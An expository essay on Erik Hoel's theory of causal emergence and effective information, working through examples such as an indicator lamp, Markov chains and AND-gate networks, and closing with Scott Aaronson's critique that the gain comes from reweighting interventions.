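# Causal emergence and effective information: can a measure of causation single out the level at which a system has goals?

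## What does it mean to describe a system at different levels?

Causal emergence is the claim that a coarse description of a system can carry more information about causes and effects than a complete description of its parts. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed it in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, and published a revised theory in 2025. The claim bears on an old dispute about whether large-scale things such as temperatures, beliefs and intentions cause anything, or whether only the particles do. It may also bear on agency. If causation singles out one level of description, that may be the level at which a system has goals, and people trying to work out an AI system's goals would like to know which level that is.

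*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) starts with a computer, which an engineer can describe as hardware circuitry, machine code or an operating system. All three descriptions are true at the same time. Hoel's other example is a thermostat in a room. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could in theory predict the thermostat's reading. But the exact arrangement of particles is a poor explanation of what caused it to read 20°C, because the reading depended on the temperature, and countless other arrangements would have led to the same reading. Hoel concludes that prediction and causation are different, and that the most detailed description can be the best for predicting the reading without being the best for explaining what caused it.

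Suppose someone says the computer wants to win at chess. The circuitry contains only voltages and switches, and the machine code contains only additions, comparisons and jumps. We use "wants to win" when we describe the machine as a player choosing a move. So two people can disagree about whether the machine has a goal while agreeing on every fact about its hardware. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues that a low-level description of an AI system does not make a description of it as an agent incorrect, any more than neuroscience makes it incorrect to say that people vote for reasons. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the agent description is merely allowed or is better than its rivals in some way that does not depend on who is asking.

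### Grouping states

The microscale is the most detailed description of a system that a given study uses. For a computer, it might include the logic gates but leave out the atoms. A microstate is one complete state of the system at the microscale. A coarse-graining sorts the microstates into groups and treats all the members of a group alike. Each group is a macrostate, and the description in terms of groups is a macroscale.

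Take an indicator lamp that can show red, orange or green. There are exactly five ways to group its three states:

| Grouping | What one can still tell |
|---|---|
| (red) (orange) (green) | the exact colour; this is the microscale |
| (red, orange) (green) | whether the lamp is green |
| (red, green) (orange) | whether the lamp is orange |
| (orange, green) (red) | whether the lamp is red |
| (red, orange, green) | nothing about the colour |

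The number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of states. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, eight in 4,140 and ten in 115,975. Most of these groupings are useless, as Hoel says of a description that lumps a computer's logic gates together at random. Any theory meant to identify the right level needs a way to search the groupings, or a shortcut that avoids checking them all.

List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, extends the same idea to whole sciences. One way he defines a level is as a partition of the possible states of the world into classes, where states in the same class can't be distinguished using that level's concepts. One level is higher than another if its partition is strictly coarser. Two levels therefore need not be ranked one above the other. Biology and geology, for example, may both be higher than physics with neither higher than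 the other. Similarly, for the lamp, "green or not" and "red or not" are both coarser than the exact colour, but neither is coarser than the other.

### Supervenience and multiple realisability

The lamp's colour determines whether it is green. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. *Supervenience* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises it with the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", where A stands for the higher-level properties and B for the lower-level ones. A coarse-graining guarantees supervenience because it assigns each lower-level state exactly one higher-level state. The lower-level properties can still change without a change in the higher-level ones, as when the lamp goes from red to orange and remains "not green".

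Some properties of a thing, however, do not supervene on its own physical details. The encyclopedia gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, but it is still a forgery, and would sell for much less, because El Greco did not paint it. Whether a painting is genuine depends partly on its history, and whether an object has a purpose may also depend on things outside it.

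Multiple realisability means that many detailed states can correspond to the same coarse state. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a 2017 report on Hoel's work, describes groups of ten neurons, each either firing or silent. Each group has 1,024 possible firing patterns. Counting only how many neurons fire reduces these to eleven states, and 210 different patterns give a count of six. Software is also multiply realisable, since no single physical process occurs on all the kinds of hardware that can run a "copy" command, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* notes.

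Philosophers have used this to argue that higher-level sciences cannot be reduced to physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and intends can predict that the next digit will almost certainly be another 1. An account in terms of neurons and muscles covers one way of learning the number and one way of moving the finger, so it misses the generalisation that holds across all the other ways.

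The reply is that multiple realisability is common in cases where reduction plainly succeeded. Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas, something slightly different in a solid and something else in a plasma, yet physicists still regard it as a textbook case of reduction, carried out separately for each kind of matter. So Pylyshyn's example supports the usefulness of coarse descriptions, which few people dispute, but it is weaker evidence that coarse states have causal powers that their realisers lack.

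### Transition matrices and interventions

To get from states to causes one needs a rule for how the system changes. Let the lamp have two modes. In one it flickers at random between red and orange, and in the other it stays green. It never changes mode by itself. A transition matrix is a table that gives, for each present state, the probability of each next state:

| Present state | Next: red | Next: orange | Next: green |
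|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Orange | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grouping red and orange as "flickering" shrinks the table to two rows, in which flickering always leads to flickering and green always leads to green. Grouping orange with green works badly because orange turns red half the time and green never does, so the pair's probability of turning red depends on which of the two colours is showing. Hoel discards such groupings. He requires dynamical consistency, which means that the macroscale's dynamics must match the result of running the microscale first and grouping afterwards.

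Each row of the matrix is supposed to give what would happen if someone put the lamp in that state. Intervening in this way is different from observing the lamp in that state. The philosopher James Woodward (2007) illustrates the difference with a barometer. Atmospheric pressure is a common cause of the barometer's reading and of storms. Suppose pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, the barometer reads "low" on exactly those days, and storms follow on 16 of them and on 4 of the other 80. Someone who observes a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand every morning, there will still be storms on 20 days in 100, a probability of 0.2, because the needle has no influence on the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(barometer = low), to distinguish it from observing a low reading.

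In a model, an intervention replaces one rule and leaves the others alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill with its knob set to 3, so that the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame is to replace the rule that ties it to the gas and the igniter with "flame = 1". The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because an intervention changes a variable's effects and not its causes. A randomised drug trial has the same logic, since a coin flip overrides whatever would normally decide who takes the drug. An intervention does not have to be carried out by a human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a causal process that comes from outside in the appropriate way. If interventions did require humans, every measure built on them would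 be relative to human observers from the start.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero. In the lamp's matrix, the red and orange rows each have an entropy of 1 bit, and the green row has zero.

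Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known. If an analyst sets the lamp to each of its three colours equally often, the next colour is also equally likely to be any of the three, so its entropy is 1.585 bits. Once the analyst's choice is known, the remaining entropy is 1 bit for red or orange and 0 bits for green, an average of 0.667 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

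An observer who never touches the lamp, and happens to find it green, gets a mutual information of zero. The lamp stays green, so there is no uncertainty to remove, although the lamp's workings are exactly the same. Hoel objects to measures of emergence that rely on observed data because they depend on how varied the system's history has been. His first theory used the mutual information obtained by setting all states equally often, called effective information. This measure doesn't depend on the system's history, but it does depend on the analyst's choice to give every state equal weight.

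### Goals and the privileged level

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting a system's behaviour by supposing that it is trying to bring something about. The classic account is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how one might predict a chess computer's moves. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of nature to the computer's physical state. Taking the design stance means assuming that its parts work as intended, and one can do this at several levels, depending on whether the smallest parts considered are strategy-generators, multipliers or transistors. Neither stance could in practice predict the moves of the best programs of the time. An opponent did better to take the intentional stance, assuming that the machine had certain information and goals and working out the most rational move.

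In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. A chess computer's opponent, redesigner and repairman can each adopt a different stance without making a mistake. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, takes the firmer view that although anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, its success or failure is a perfectly objective fact. On this view, super-physicists from Mars who predicted the movement of every particle on Wall Street without ever thinking of anyone as buying shares would miss a real pattern.

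Goal attribution raises the question of level because it ignores detail. We can predict the chess machine's moves from its goals and information without considering its circuits, and we would make the same prediction for a different machine with the same goals and information. A goal, if it is anything in the system at all, looks like a coarse state that many different physical states could realise. It may also depend on things outside the system. Dennett remarks that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected differently. If so, the mechanism's purpose depends on its surroundings, as the authenticity of the El Greco depends on facts outside the canvas, and no grouping of the mechanism's internal states will reveal that purpose unless the description also includes the surroundings.

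It is harder to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour than a chess machine's. With an animal, an observer can usually assume drives such as food, safety and mating, and infer its beliefs from its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and deny that goal-directedness has any objective measure. In their view, researchers measure how well a formal model fits a system, and that fit cannot easily distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin.

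List disagrees. If we cannot explain a system well without treating it as an agent, he takes that as evidence that it really is one, much as physicists take the success of explanations that invoke gravity as evidence for gravity. He uses a causal test for whether an agent's states control its actions. An intention passes if the action would not have happened without it and would still have happened with it in other, similar circumstances. An exact pattern of firing neurons tends to fail the first condition, because without it a slightly different pattern would probably have realised the same intention and led to the same action.

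Hoel proposes to quantify this kind of reasoning. He told Quanta that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". In the same article, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found little in Hoel's argument that the most orthodox reductionist would reject, since people already use more abstract descriptions to get useful predictions and causal stories. The question between them is whether facts about causation privilege one level of description, or whether observers choose the level that suits their purposes and the causal measures merely reflect that choice. For Hoel to be right, a coarse description must score higher because of how the system works, and the advantage must persist under reasonable changes in how the analyst groups the states, sets them and scores the result.

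## How can a coarse description carry more effective information than a detailed one?

The indicator lamp is a small case of causal emergence. Setting its three colours equally often gave 0.918 bits of effective information. If the analyst instead sets it to "flickering" and to green equally often, the setting fully determines the next macrostate, and the effective information is 1 bit.

Grouping states only discards detail, so it cannot raise the score by itself. If the analyst kept the original settings and merely stopped telling red from orange, the score would stay at 0.918 bits. The score rises here because the settings change along with the grouping, so that the lamp now starts out green in half of the trials instead of a third. Critics accept the arithmetic but dispute whether that change is fair.

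### From parts of a brain to whole systems

Effective information began as a tool for studying consciousness. In *Measuring information integration*, Tononi and Sporns (2003) wanted to measure how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. They divide a system into two parts, A and B, inject maximum-entropy noise into A's outgoing connections, and measure the resulting entropy in B. The effective information from A to B is the mutual information between the noise and B's response. Because the noise comes from outside, B cannot have caused it, so any information the noise and B's response share must be due to A's effects on B.

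According to Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, effective information from A to B is high if different outputs from A produce different firing patterns in B. It is low or zero if A's outputs have little effect on B or always have the same effect. The sensor of a digital camera is an extreme case. It may contain a million photodiodes, but none of them affects any other, so the effective information between any two halves of the sensor is zero.

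In the same paper, Tononi expected the brain to integrate more information when the elements are small columns of neurons than when they are single neurons, because a column firing together has a larger effect on the rest of the brain than scattered firing does. He expected the value to be extremely low when the elements are whole brain areas. He offered no calculation for this.

In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) stopped dividing the system into two parts and instead let A be the whole system now and B the same system one time step later. This made effective information (EI) a score for an entire transition matrix, so one can compute it for a macroscale as easily as for a microscale. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, Hoel (2017) restated EI as the mutual information between an intervention distribution and the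 distribution of its effects, which made the link to communication theory explicit.

Hoel defends setting all states equally often by comparing the procedure to a randomised trial. He also gives the example of a light switch, whose causal connection to the bulb does not depend on how often anyone uses it. For a macroscale, the analyst gives each macrostate the same probability and divides it evenly among its microstates. Recent work, including *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), keeps this rule.

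### Noise and convergence

Take a system with *n* states and set it to each of them with probability 1/*n*. Row *i* of the transition matrix gives the probabilities of the next state after the system is set to state *i*. The average of all the rows gives the overall probabilities of the next state. Then

EI = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *i* of D(row *i* ‖ average row),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how far one distribution differs from another. For distributions *p* and *q*, D(*p* ‖ *q*) is the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*), and it is zero when the two are identical. Each term in the formula is the effect information of one state, meaning the difference it makes to the system's future that the system was set to that state and not to one chosen at random. EI is the average of these differences. An equivalent formula is easier to calculate with:

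EI = H(average row) − the average of H(row *i*).

The largest possible value is log₂ *n*, which requires every state to lead with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to. There are two ways to fall short of it. A state may lead to several different next states, which is noise, or several states may lead to the same next state. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi measure the two separately:

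determinism = 1 − (the average of H(row *i*)) / log₂ *n*

degeneracy = 1 − H(average row) / log₂ *n*

Determinism is 1 if each state has a single possible successor and 0 if every state could lead to any state with equal probability. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor, and 0 if the next states are, overall, equally likely. Determinism minus degeneracy is the effectiveness. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that effectiveness equals EI divided by log₂ *n*, so

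EI = effectiveness × log₂ *n*.

EI is therefore the product of a quality score between 0 and 1 and the size of the system in bits. (The revised theory drops the size and keeps the quality score under the name CP. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) writes it as determinism plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is 1 minus degeneracy.)

Hoel illustrates the range with three chains of four states each. In the one-to-one chain, state 1 leads to state 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 back to 1. In the mixed chain, states 1 and 2 each lead to states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each, while states 3 and 4 both lead to state 4. In the random chain, every state leads to each of the four states with probability 1/4.

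| Chain | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average row of the mixed chain is 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, with an entropy of 1.79 bits. The chain's four rows have entropies of 1.585, 1.585, 0 and 0 bits, which average 0.79. The EI is the difference, 1 bit. Noise in states 1 and 2 accounts for most of the shortfall from 2 bits, and the convergence of states 3 and 4 accounts for the rest. If all four states led to state 4, there would be no noise, but the EI would be zero because the choice of starting state would make no difference.

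Multiplying by size distinguishes between systems that work equally well. A light switch that reliably controls a bulb has an effectiveness of 1, and so does a dial with 256 settings that reliably controls a bulb with 256 levels of brightness. The EI is 1 bit for the switch and 8 bits for the dial. Hoel regards this as a merit of the measure, since someone with the dial has far more control over the light. Multiplying by size also means that a macroscale, which always has fewer states, starts at a disadvantage. This is probably one reason EI was the most conservative of more than a dozen measures of causation examined in *Consilience in Causation*.

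Published figures for "EI" can refer to different quantities. *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) gives the "EI" of the three chains as 1, 0.5 and 0, but these values measure effectiveness, not effective information in bits.

### Eight states, seven of them noisy

Hoel's simplest example of causal emergence is a Markov chain with eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the chain moves to each of those seven states with probability 1/7. Once in state 8, it always stays there.

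We set the chain to each of its eight states with probability 1/8. State 8 always leads to itself, and no other state leads to it, so it is the next state with probability 1/8. Each of the others is the next state with probability 7/8 × 1/7, which is also 1/8. All eight outcomes are equally likely, so the entropy of the next state is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Given the current state, that entropy is log₂ 7 = 2.807 bits for each of the seven noisy states and zero for state 8, an average of 2.456 bits. The EI is 3 − 2.456 = 0.544 bits (Hoel prints 0.55). Degeneracy is zero, and determinism and effectiveness are both 0.18.

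The score is low because it averages the effect information of the single states, and most of them have very little. Setting the chain to state 8 rules out seven of the eight possible outcomes and gives 3 bits. Setting it to state 3 rules out only state 8 and gives log₂(8/7) = 0.19 bits. Seven of every eight trials give this smaller amount.

Suppose the analyst now groups states 1 to 7 into one macrostate and leaves state 8 on its own. To set the chain to the large macrostate, the analyst picks one of its seven members at random. Whichever it is, the chain stays inside the group. In the new two-state matrix, each state leads to itself with certainty, so the effectiveness is 1 and the EI is 1 bit, which is 0.456 bits more than at the microscale.

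The system's size fell from 3 bits to 1, a factor of 3, while its effectiveness rose from 0.18 to 1, a factor of about 5.5. EI is the product of the two, so it rose. In general, a macroscale has higher EI than its microscale whenever its effectiveness grows by a larger factor than its size shrinks. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi also write the change in EI as the sum of a gain from effectiveness and a loss from size. The gain is the rise in effectiveness multiplied by the macroscale's size, here (1 − 0.18) × 1 = +0.82 bits. The loss is the microscale's effectiveness multiplied by the change in size, here 0.18 × (1 − 3) = −0.36 bits. Coarse-graining a system with nonzero effectiveness always causes this loss, so emergence requires a larger gain.

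The lamp is the same example with two noisy states instead of seven. One can add as many noisy states as one likes:

| Number of states | EI of the microscale (bits) | EI with the noisy states grouped (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the lamp) | 0.918 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.544 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.081 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 1 |

As the number of microscale states grows, the microscale's EI approaches zero while the macroscale's stays at 1 bit. Hoel concludes that only the size of the macroscale, log₂ of its number of states, limits how much causal emergence is possible.

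The microscale scores only 0.011 bits because EI averages over interventions, and 999 of the 1,000 interventions at that scale do almost nothing to narrow down what comes next. The table with 1,000 rows still leaves nothing out. Someone who had it could see that the last state always leads to itself and that the others never reach it, which is enough to write the table with two rows, but nobody could recover the large table from the small one.

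The grouped states don't have to behave identically either. In another version of the chain, Hoel gives each of the seven noisy states its own transition probabilities. State 2, for example, returns to itself with probability 3/7, while state 5 never does. The microscale's EI is then 0.81 bits, about 0.26 of which come from differences among the seven states. Grouping the states discards those 0.26 bits, but the macroscale's EI is still higher, at 1 bit. So a macroscale can have higher EI than the microscale even though it ignores distinctions that affect what happens next.

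### Emergence without noise

All the gains so far came from averaging away noise, but causal emergence can also occur in a fully deterministic system. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi show this with a network of six AND gates, elements that switch on only if both of their inputs were on a moment earlier.

The gates form three pairs arranged in a ring, and each gate takes its inputs from both gates in the previous pair. If the previous pair is 11 (both on), the next pair becomes 11. If it is 00, 01 or 10, the next pair becomes 00. No chance is involved, so determinism is 1. But three different causes have the same effect, and no pair ever enters 01 or 10 unless an analyst sets it to that state.

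The network has 64 states, so its EI can be at most 6 bits. When the analyst sets all 64 equally often, each pair next becomes 11 a quarter of the time and 00 otherwise. This distribution has an entropy of 0.811 bits per pair, or 2.43 bits for all three pairs. The network has no noise to subtract, so its EI is 2.43 bits. Degeneracy is 0.59 and effectiveness is 0.41.

At the best macroscale, a pair is "on" if it is 11 and "off" otherwise. Each pair then copies the state of the pair before it. There are eight macrostates, each with its own successor, so degeneracy falls to zero, effectiveness rises to 1, and the EI is the full 3 bits. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016), a preprint, uses the network again. The published version replaces it with a four-state chain in which three states lead to state 1 and the fourth leads to itself. This chain is one pair of the AND gates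 in another form, and coarse-graining raises its EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

Degeneracy makes it hard to infer the past. Someone who finds a pair at 00 can't tell which of three states the earlier pair was in, but someone who finds it "off" knows that the earlier pair was off. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi prove that EI takes the same value whether one averages the information each cause gives about its effects or the information each effect gives about its causes. A macroscale that makes the past easier to infer therefore scores higher even if the future was already certain.

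In a noisy network of four AND gates, with 16 states, grouping the gates into two pairs reduces both noise and degeneracy. Determinism rises from 0.34 to 0.78 and degeneracy falls from 0.05 to 0.006, so the reduction in noise accounts for 91% of the improvement.

| System | Microscale EI | Macroscale EI | Gain from effectiveness | Loss from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state chain | 0.54 | 1.00 | +0.82 | −0.36 |
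| Four noisy AND gates | 1.15 | 1.55 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Six AND gates | 2.43 | 3.00 | +1.79 | −1.22 |

Time can be coarse-grained too. In one example, two neuron-like elements respond to a burst of two spikes with a burst of two spikes. Over a single time step the EI is only 0.16 bits, because one step is too short to contain a burst. Over two steps it is 1.38 bits, and when the analyst treats two steps as one and counts only "burst" or "no burst", it reaches the full 2 bits. The researchers' largest example groups nine such elements into three clusters and pairs of time steps into single steps, which raises the EI from 0.59 to 3.51 bits. The researchers designed these toy systems to show the effect, so the examples prove that causal emergence is possible but don't show how common it is.

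### Finding the best macroscale

The first theory defines the amount of causal emergence as the EI of the macroscale minus the EI of the microscale, and takes the grouping with the highest EI to be the best causal model of the system. If every grouping scores lower than the microscale, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi speak of causal reduction, and the microscale is the best model. To find out which holds, one computes the EI of each grouping. The lamp has only five:

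| Grouping of the lamp's colours | EI (bits) |
|---|---|
| (red) (orange) (green) | 0.918 |
| (red, orange) (green) | 1 |
| (red, green) (orange) | 0.049 |
| (orange, green) (red) | 0.049 |
| (red, orange, green) | 0 |

Coarseness alone does not raise effective information. Two of the coarse groupings have almost none, while one has more than the microscale. In some systems, no macroscale has more than the microscale. The mixed chain with four states has 14 groupings besides its microscale, and all of them fall short of the microscale's 1 bit. The closest, which merges states 1 and 2, has 0.92 bits.

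Checking every grouping soon becomes impossible, because the six AND gates have 64 states, which can be grouped in more than 10⁶⁴ ways. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi searched a much smaller set. They group elements first and states second, and a macrostate may depend on how many elements in a group are on but not on which ones. For two gates, they allow grouping 00, 01 and 10 together and leaving 11 apart, but not grouping 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, because that requires knowing which gate is which. In their view, a macroscale that kept track of individual elements would improperly include detail from the microscale. The 2017 paper searches all groupings of a chain's states and also lets a modeller leave some states or elements out of the model, so the set of candidates has changed between versions of the theory.

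Some macroscales can be ruled out without computing their EI. A macroscale's EI cannot exceed log₂ of its number of states, so a macroscale of the AND gates needs at least six states to exceed the microscale's 2.43 bits. Its effectiveness must also be higher than the microscale's. Even with these shortcuts, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi accept that complex physical or biological systems cannot feasibly be searched exhaustively, and suggest looking for signs such as heavy interconnection and spontaneous activity. The first theory keeps only the scale with the highest EI, whereas the revised theory also considers how gains are spread over many scales.

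No search is needed if each microstate leads with certainty to a different successor, because the microscale's effectiveness is already 1 and grouping can only make the system smaller. Walker (2016) points out in *Perspective on Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* that the most fundamental level of physics may be like this. The networks with causal emergence contain irreversible logic operations, while physicists write their most fundamental laws as reversible laws of motion, under which different states never merge.

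Hoel treats it as an open question whether physics has this property. He adds that every system that isn't completely isolated is exposed to outside noise, and that the theory would still help scientists choose a scale when the lowest level is unknown or too hard to model. The point about noise seems right for a cell or a computer chip considered alone. But if the laws are deterministic and reversible, then the chip together with everything that disturbs it has an effectiveness of 1, and no macroscale of that larger system can have more EI than its microscale. In such a world, a description in terms of large-scale states could have more EI than one in terms of neurons or logic gates, but never more than the complete physical description, which is the one reductionists care about.

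### Macroscales as codes

The 2017 paper's main argument is that causal emergence is an example of something communication engineers have understood since Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. A communication channel is a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, and a table giving the probability of each output for each input. A transition matrix is the same kind of table, with the present state as the input and the next state as the output.

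Shannon found that the information a channel carries depends on how often the sender uses each input. If some inputs are easily confused with each other, a sender who uses all of them equally often can send much less information than the channel could carry. The channel's capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. It is a property of the channel, even though most senders will transmit less. Hoel similarly defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI it can reach over the available intervention distributions.

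Changing the scale changes the intervention distribution. In the eight-state chain, an analyst working at the microscale sets each state with probability 1/8. At the macroscale, the analyst sets the seven-state group half of the time, so each of its members gets a probability of 1/14 and state 8 gets 1/2. The underlying matrix is the same, but the states whose effects look alike now get half of the trials instead of seven-eighths, just as a good sender avoids inputs that the receiver will mix up.

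Hoel gives the example of sending a message through the four-state version of the chain, in which three states lead at random to one another and the fourth stays put. If each state stands for two binary digits, the message 00, 10, 11, 01, 00, 11 takes six uses of the chain. The sender puts in 2 bits per use, but noise destroys 1.19 of them on average, so only 0.81 get through and the message arrives full of errors. If any of the three noisy states instead stands for 0 and the fourth state stands for 1, each use carries one digit and the same message takes twelve uses. But it arrives without errors at 1 bit per use, which is the capacity of the chain.

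He therefore calls a macroscale an error-correcting code for causal relationships. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if the channel corrupts part of it. In the four-state chain, the redundancy is that three states all mean 0, so a random move from one of them to another causes no error. The comparison is a little loose, because Shannon's theorem about reliable communication applies to long strings of inputs encoded as blocks, while a coarse-graining applies to one step at a time. Merging states is more like choosing a sensible alphabet than designing a code. Still, the comparison explains how a smaller set of inputs can carry more information, and so where the macroscale's extra bits come from.

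Hoel also concludes from this comparison that causal emergence can occur only in systems whose causal relationships are asymmetrical. A channel is symmetric if the rows of its transition matrix are rearrangements of one another and so are the columns. Equal input probabilities already maximize the information sent through such a channel. The one-to-one chain and the random chain are both symmetric, so no macroscale can have more effective information than their microscales, even though the random chain's effective information is zero.

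The comparison with a channel is imperfect because an analyst has less freedom than a sender to choose a distribution. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi had already noted that a system is both its own input and its own output, and that the intervention distribution must correspond to a proper grouping. A sender can give any probability to any input, but an analyst who moves to a macroscale must give all the macrostates equal probabilities and divide each macrostate's probability evenly among its members. For a system with eight states, this leaves at most 4,140 distributions, one for each grouping, out of infinitely many. Causal capacity therefore cannot exceed channel capacity, but it may be lower.

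Another of Hoel's chains lets us calculate the shortfall. It has six states that each lead to any of the eight states with equal probability, and two that always stay put. The microscale's EI is 0.63 bits. Hoel raises this to 1 bit by leaving the six random states out of the model, so that the analyst only sets the chain to one of the two stable states. Grouping the six random states into a single macrostate gives 1.21 bits, more than any other grouping. The channel capacity is 1.25 bits, which a sender would reach by using the random states about 21% of the time in total and each stable state about 39% of the time. An analyst with three macrostates has to use each a third of the time, and no regrouping of the eight states gives the right proportions.

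Hoel responds by allowing more kinds of modelling choice. Besides grouping states, a modeller may fix some elements in a particular state as background conditions, or treat an element as a "black box" that varies without appearing in the model. He tested this on a network of eight elements, estimating its channel capacity by trying millions of random input distributions and improving on them step by step. As he allowed more kinds of choice, the highest EI came closer to the channel capacity. He prefers this general pattern to a fixed rule about which choices are allowed.

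That makes the analogy more accurate but makes causal capacity a less suitable guide to the right level. Channel capacity depends only on the transition matrix, and the input distribution that achieves it need not correspond to any level of description, as the 21% and 39% show. Maximizing EI does pick out a level, but that level depends on which models the analyst is willing to consider. In the chain with six random states, an analyst who may only leave states out can reach 1 bit by keeping just the two stable states. An analyst who may group states will prefer a model with three macrostates, one of which stands for all the random states that the first model omits.

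## Does the gain come from the system or from the choice of interventions?

The two scores for the eight-state chain come from different experiments. To score the microscale, the analyst starts the chain in state 8 in one trial out of eight. To score the macroscale, the analyst starts it there in one trial out of two. In June 2017, a few days after Quanta Magazine reported on Hoel's work, Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, argued that this difference accounts for the whole gain. (The title is a joke, which the second half of the post turns into a lament about American politics.)

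### Matching the weights

Aaronson uses a variant of the chain in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. This variant replaces the noise in Hoel's chain with convergence, but the scores are still 0.54 bits for the microscale and 1 bit for the macroscale.

Equal weights on the eight microstates add up to 7/8 for the group of seven and 1/8 for state 8, but Hoel's procedure gives each of these two macrostates a weight of 1/2. Aaronson calls this "a normalization issue". He thinks that if we are comparing the two scales directly, each macrostate's weight should be the sum of its members' weights.

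It is easy to redo the calculation his way. Each macrostate leads to itself with certainty, so there is no noise to subtract, and the mutual information is just the entropy of the starting macrostate:

(7/8) × log₂(8/7) + (1/8) × log₂ 8 = 0.169 + 0.375 = 0.544 bits.

That is exactly the microscale's score, and the gain of 0.456 bits has disappeared.

An analyst can also apply the macroscale weights at the microscale. Hoel's macroscale trials give state 8 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other seven states 1/14. Suppose the analyst keeps these probabilities but records the exact microstate before and after each step. For Hoel's noisy chain, the next microstate then has an entropy of 2.404 bits, of which 1.404 bits remain once the starting microstate is known. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, the same as for the macroscale.

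| Share of trials that start in state 8 | Microscale (bits) | Macroscale (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Causal emergence in this chain is the difference between the microscale's score in the top row and the macroscale's score in the bottom row. The two scales have the same score within each row.

### The data-processing inequality

With matched weights, no macroscale of any system can score higher than its microscale. This follows from a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality, which several people raised in the comments on Aaronson's post. Let X be the microstate the analyst sets, Y the next microstate, and g the grouping that turns a microstate into its macrostate. Then

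I(g(X); g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y).

The idea behind the proof is that anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, but not the other way round. One can divide the information in the microstate into two parts:

I(X; Y) = I(g(X); Y) + I(X; Y | g(X)).

The last term is what the exact microstate adds for someone who already knows the macrostate. It can be zero but not negative. The same reasoning applies to Y, and the two steps together give the inequality. The proof assumes that both sides describe the same trials. Hoel's comparison doesn't meet that condition, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

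The two scales score equally only if the grouping discards nothing that matters, as in the eight-state chain where the seven noisy states all behave alike. In the other version of the chain, each noisy state has its own transition probabilities, and the microscale scores higher whichever weights we use. It has 0.81 bits against the macroscale's 0.54 if the analyst sets the microstates equally often, and 1.15 bits against 1 if the analyst sets the macrostates equally often.

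We can therefore split the change in effective information into two steps, first grouping the states while keeping the same trials, and then changing the trials:

| System | Microscale, equal weights | Macroscale, same trials | Macroscale, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator lamp | 0.918 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Eight-state chain | 0.544 | 0.544 | 1 |
| Eight-state chain, noisy states differ | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1 |
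| Six AND gates | 2.43 | 2.43 | 3 |

Grouping either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, so all of the gain comes from the new weights on the interventions. In the network of AND gates, for example, each pair of gates starts "on" in a quarter of the trials at the microscale and in half of them at the macroscale. That change adds 0.57 bits, the network's entire causal emergence.

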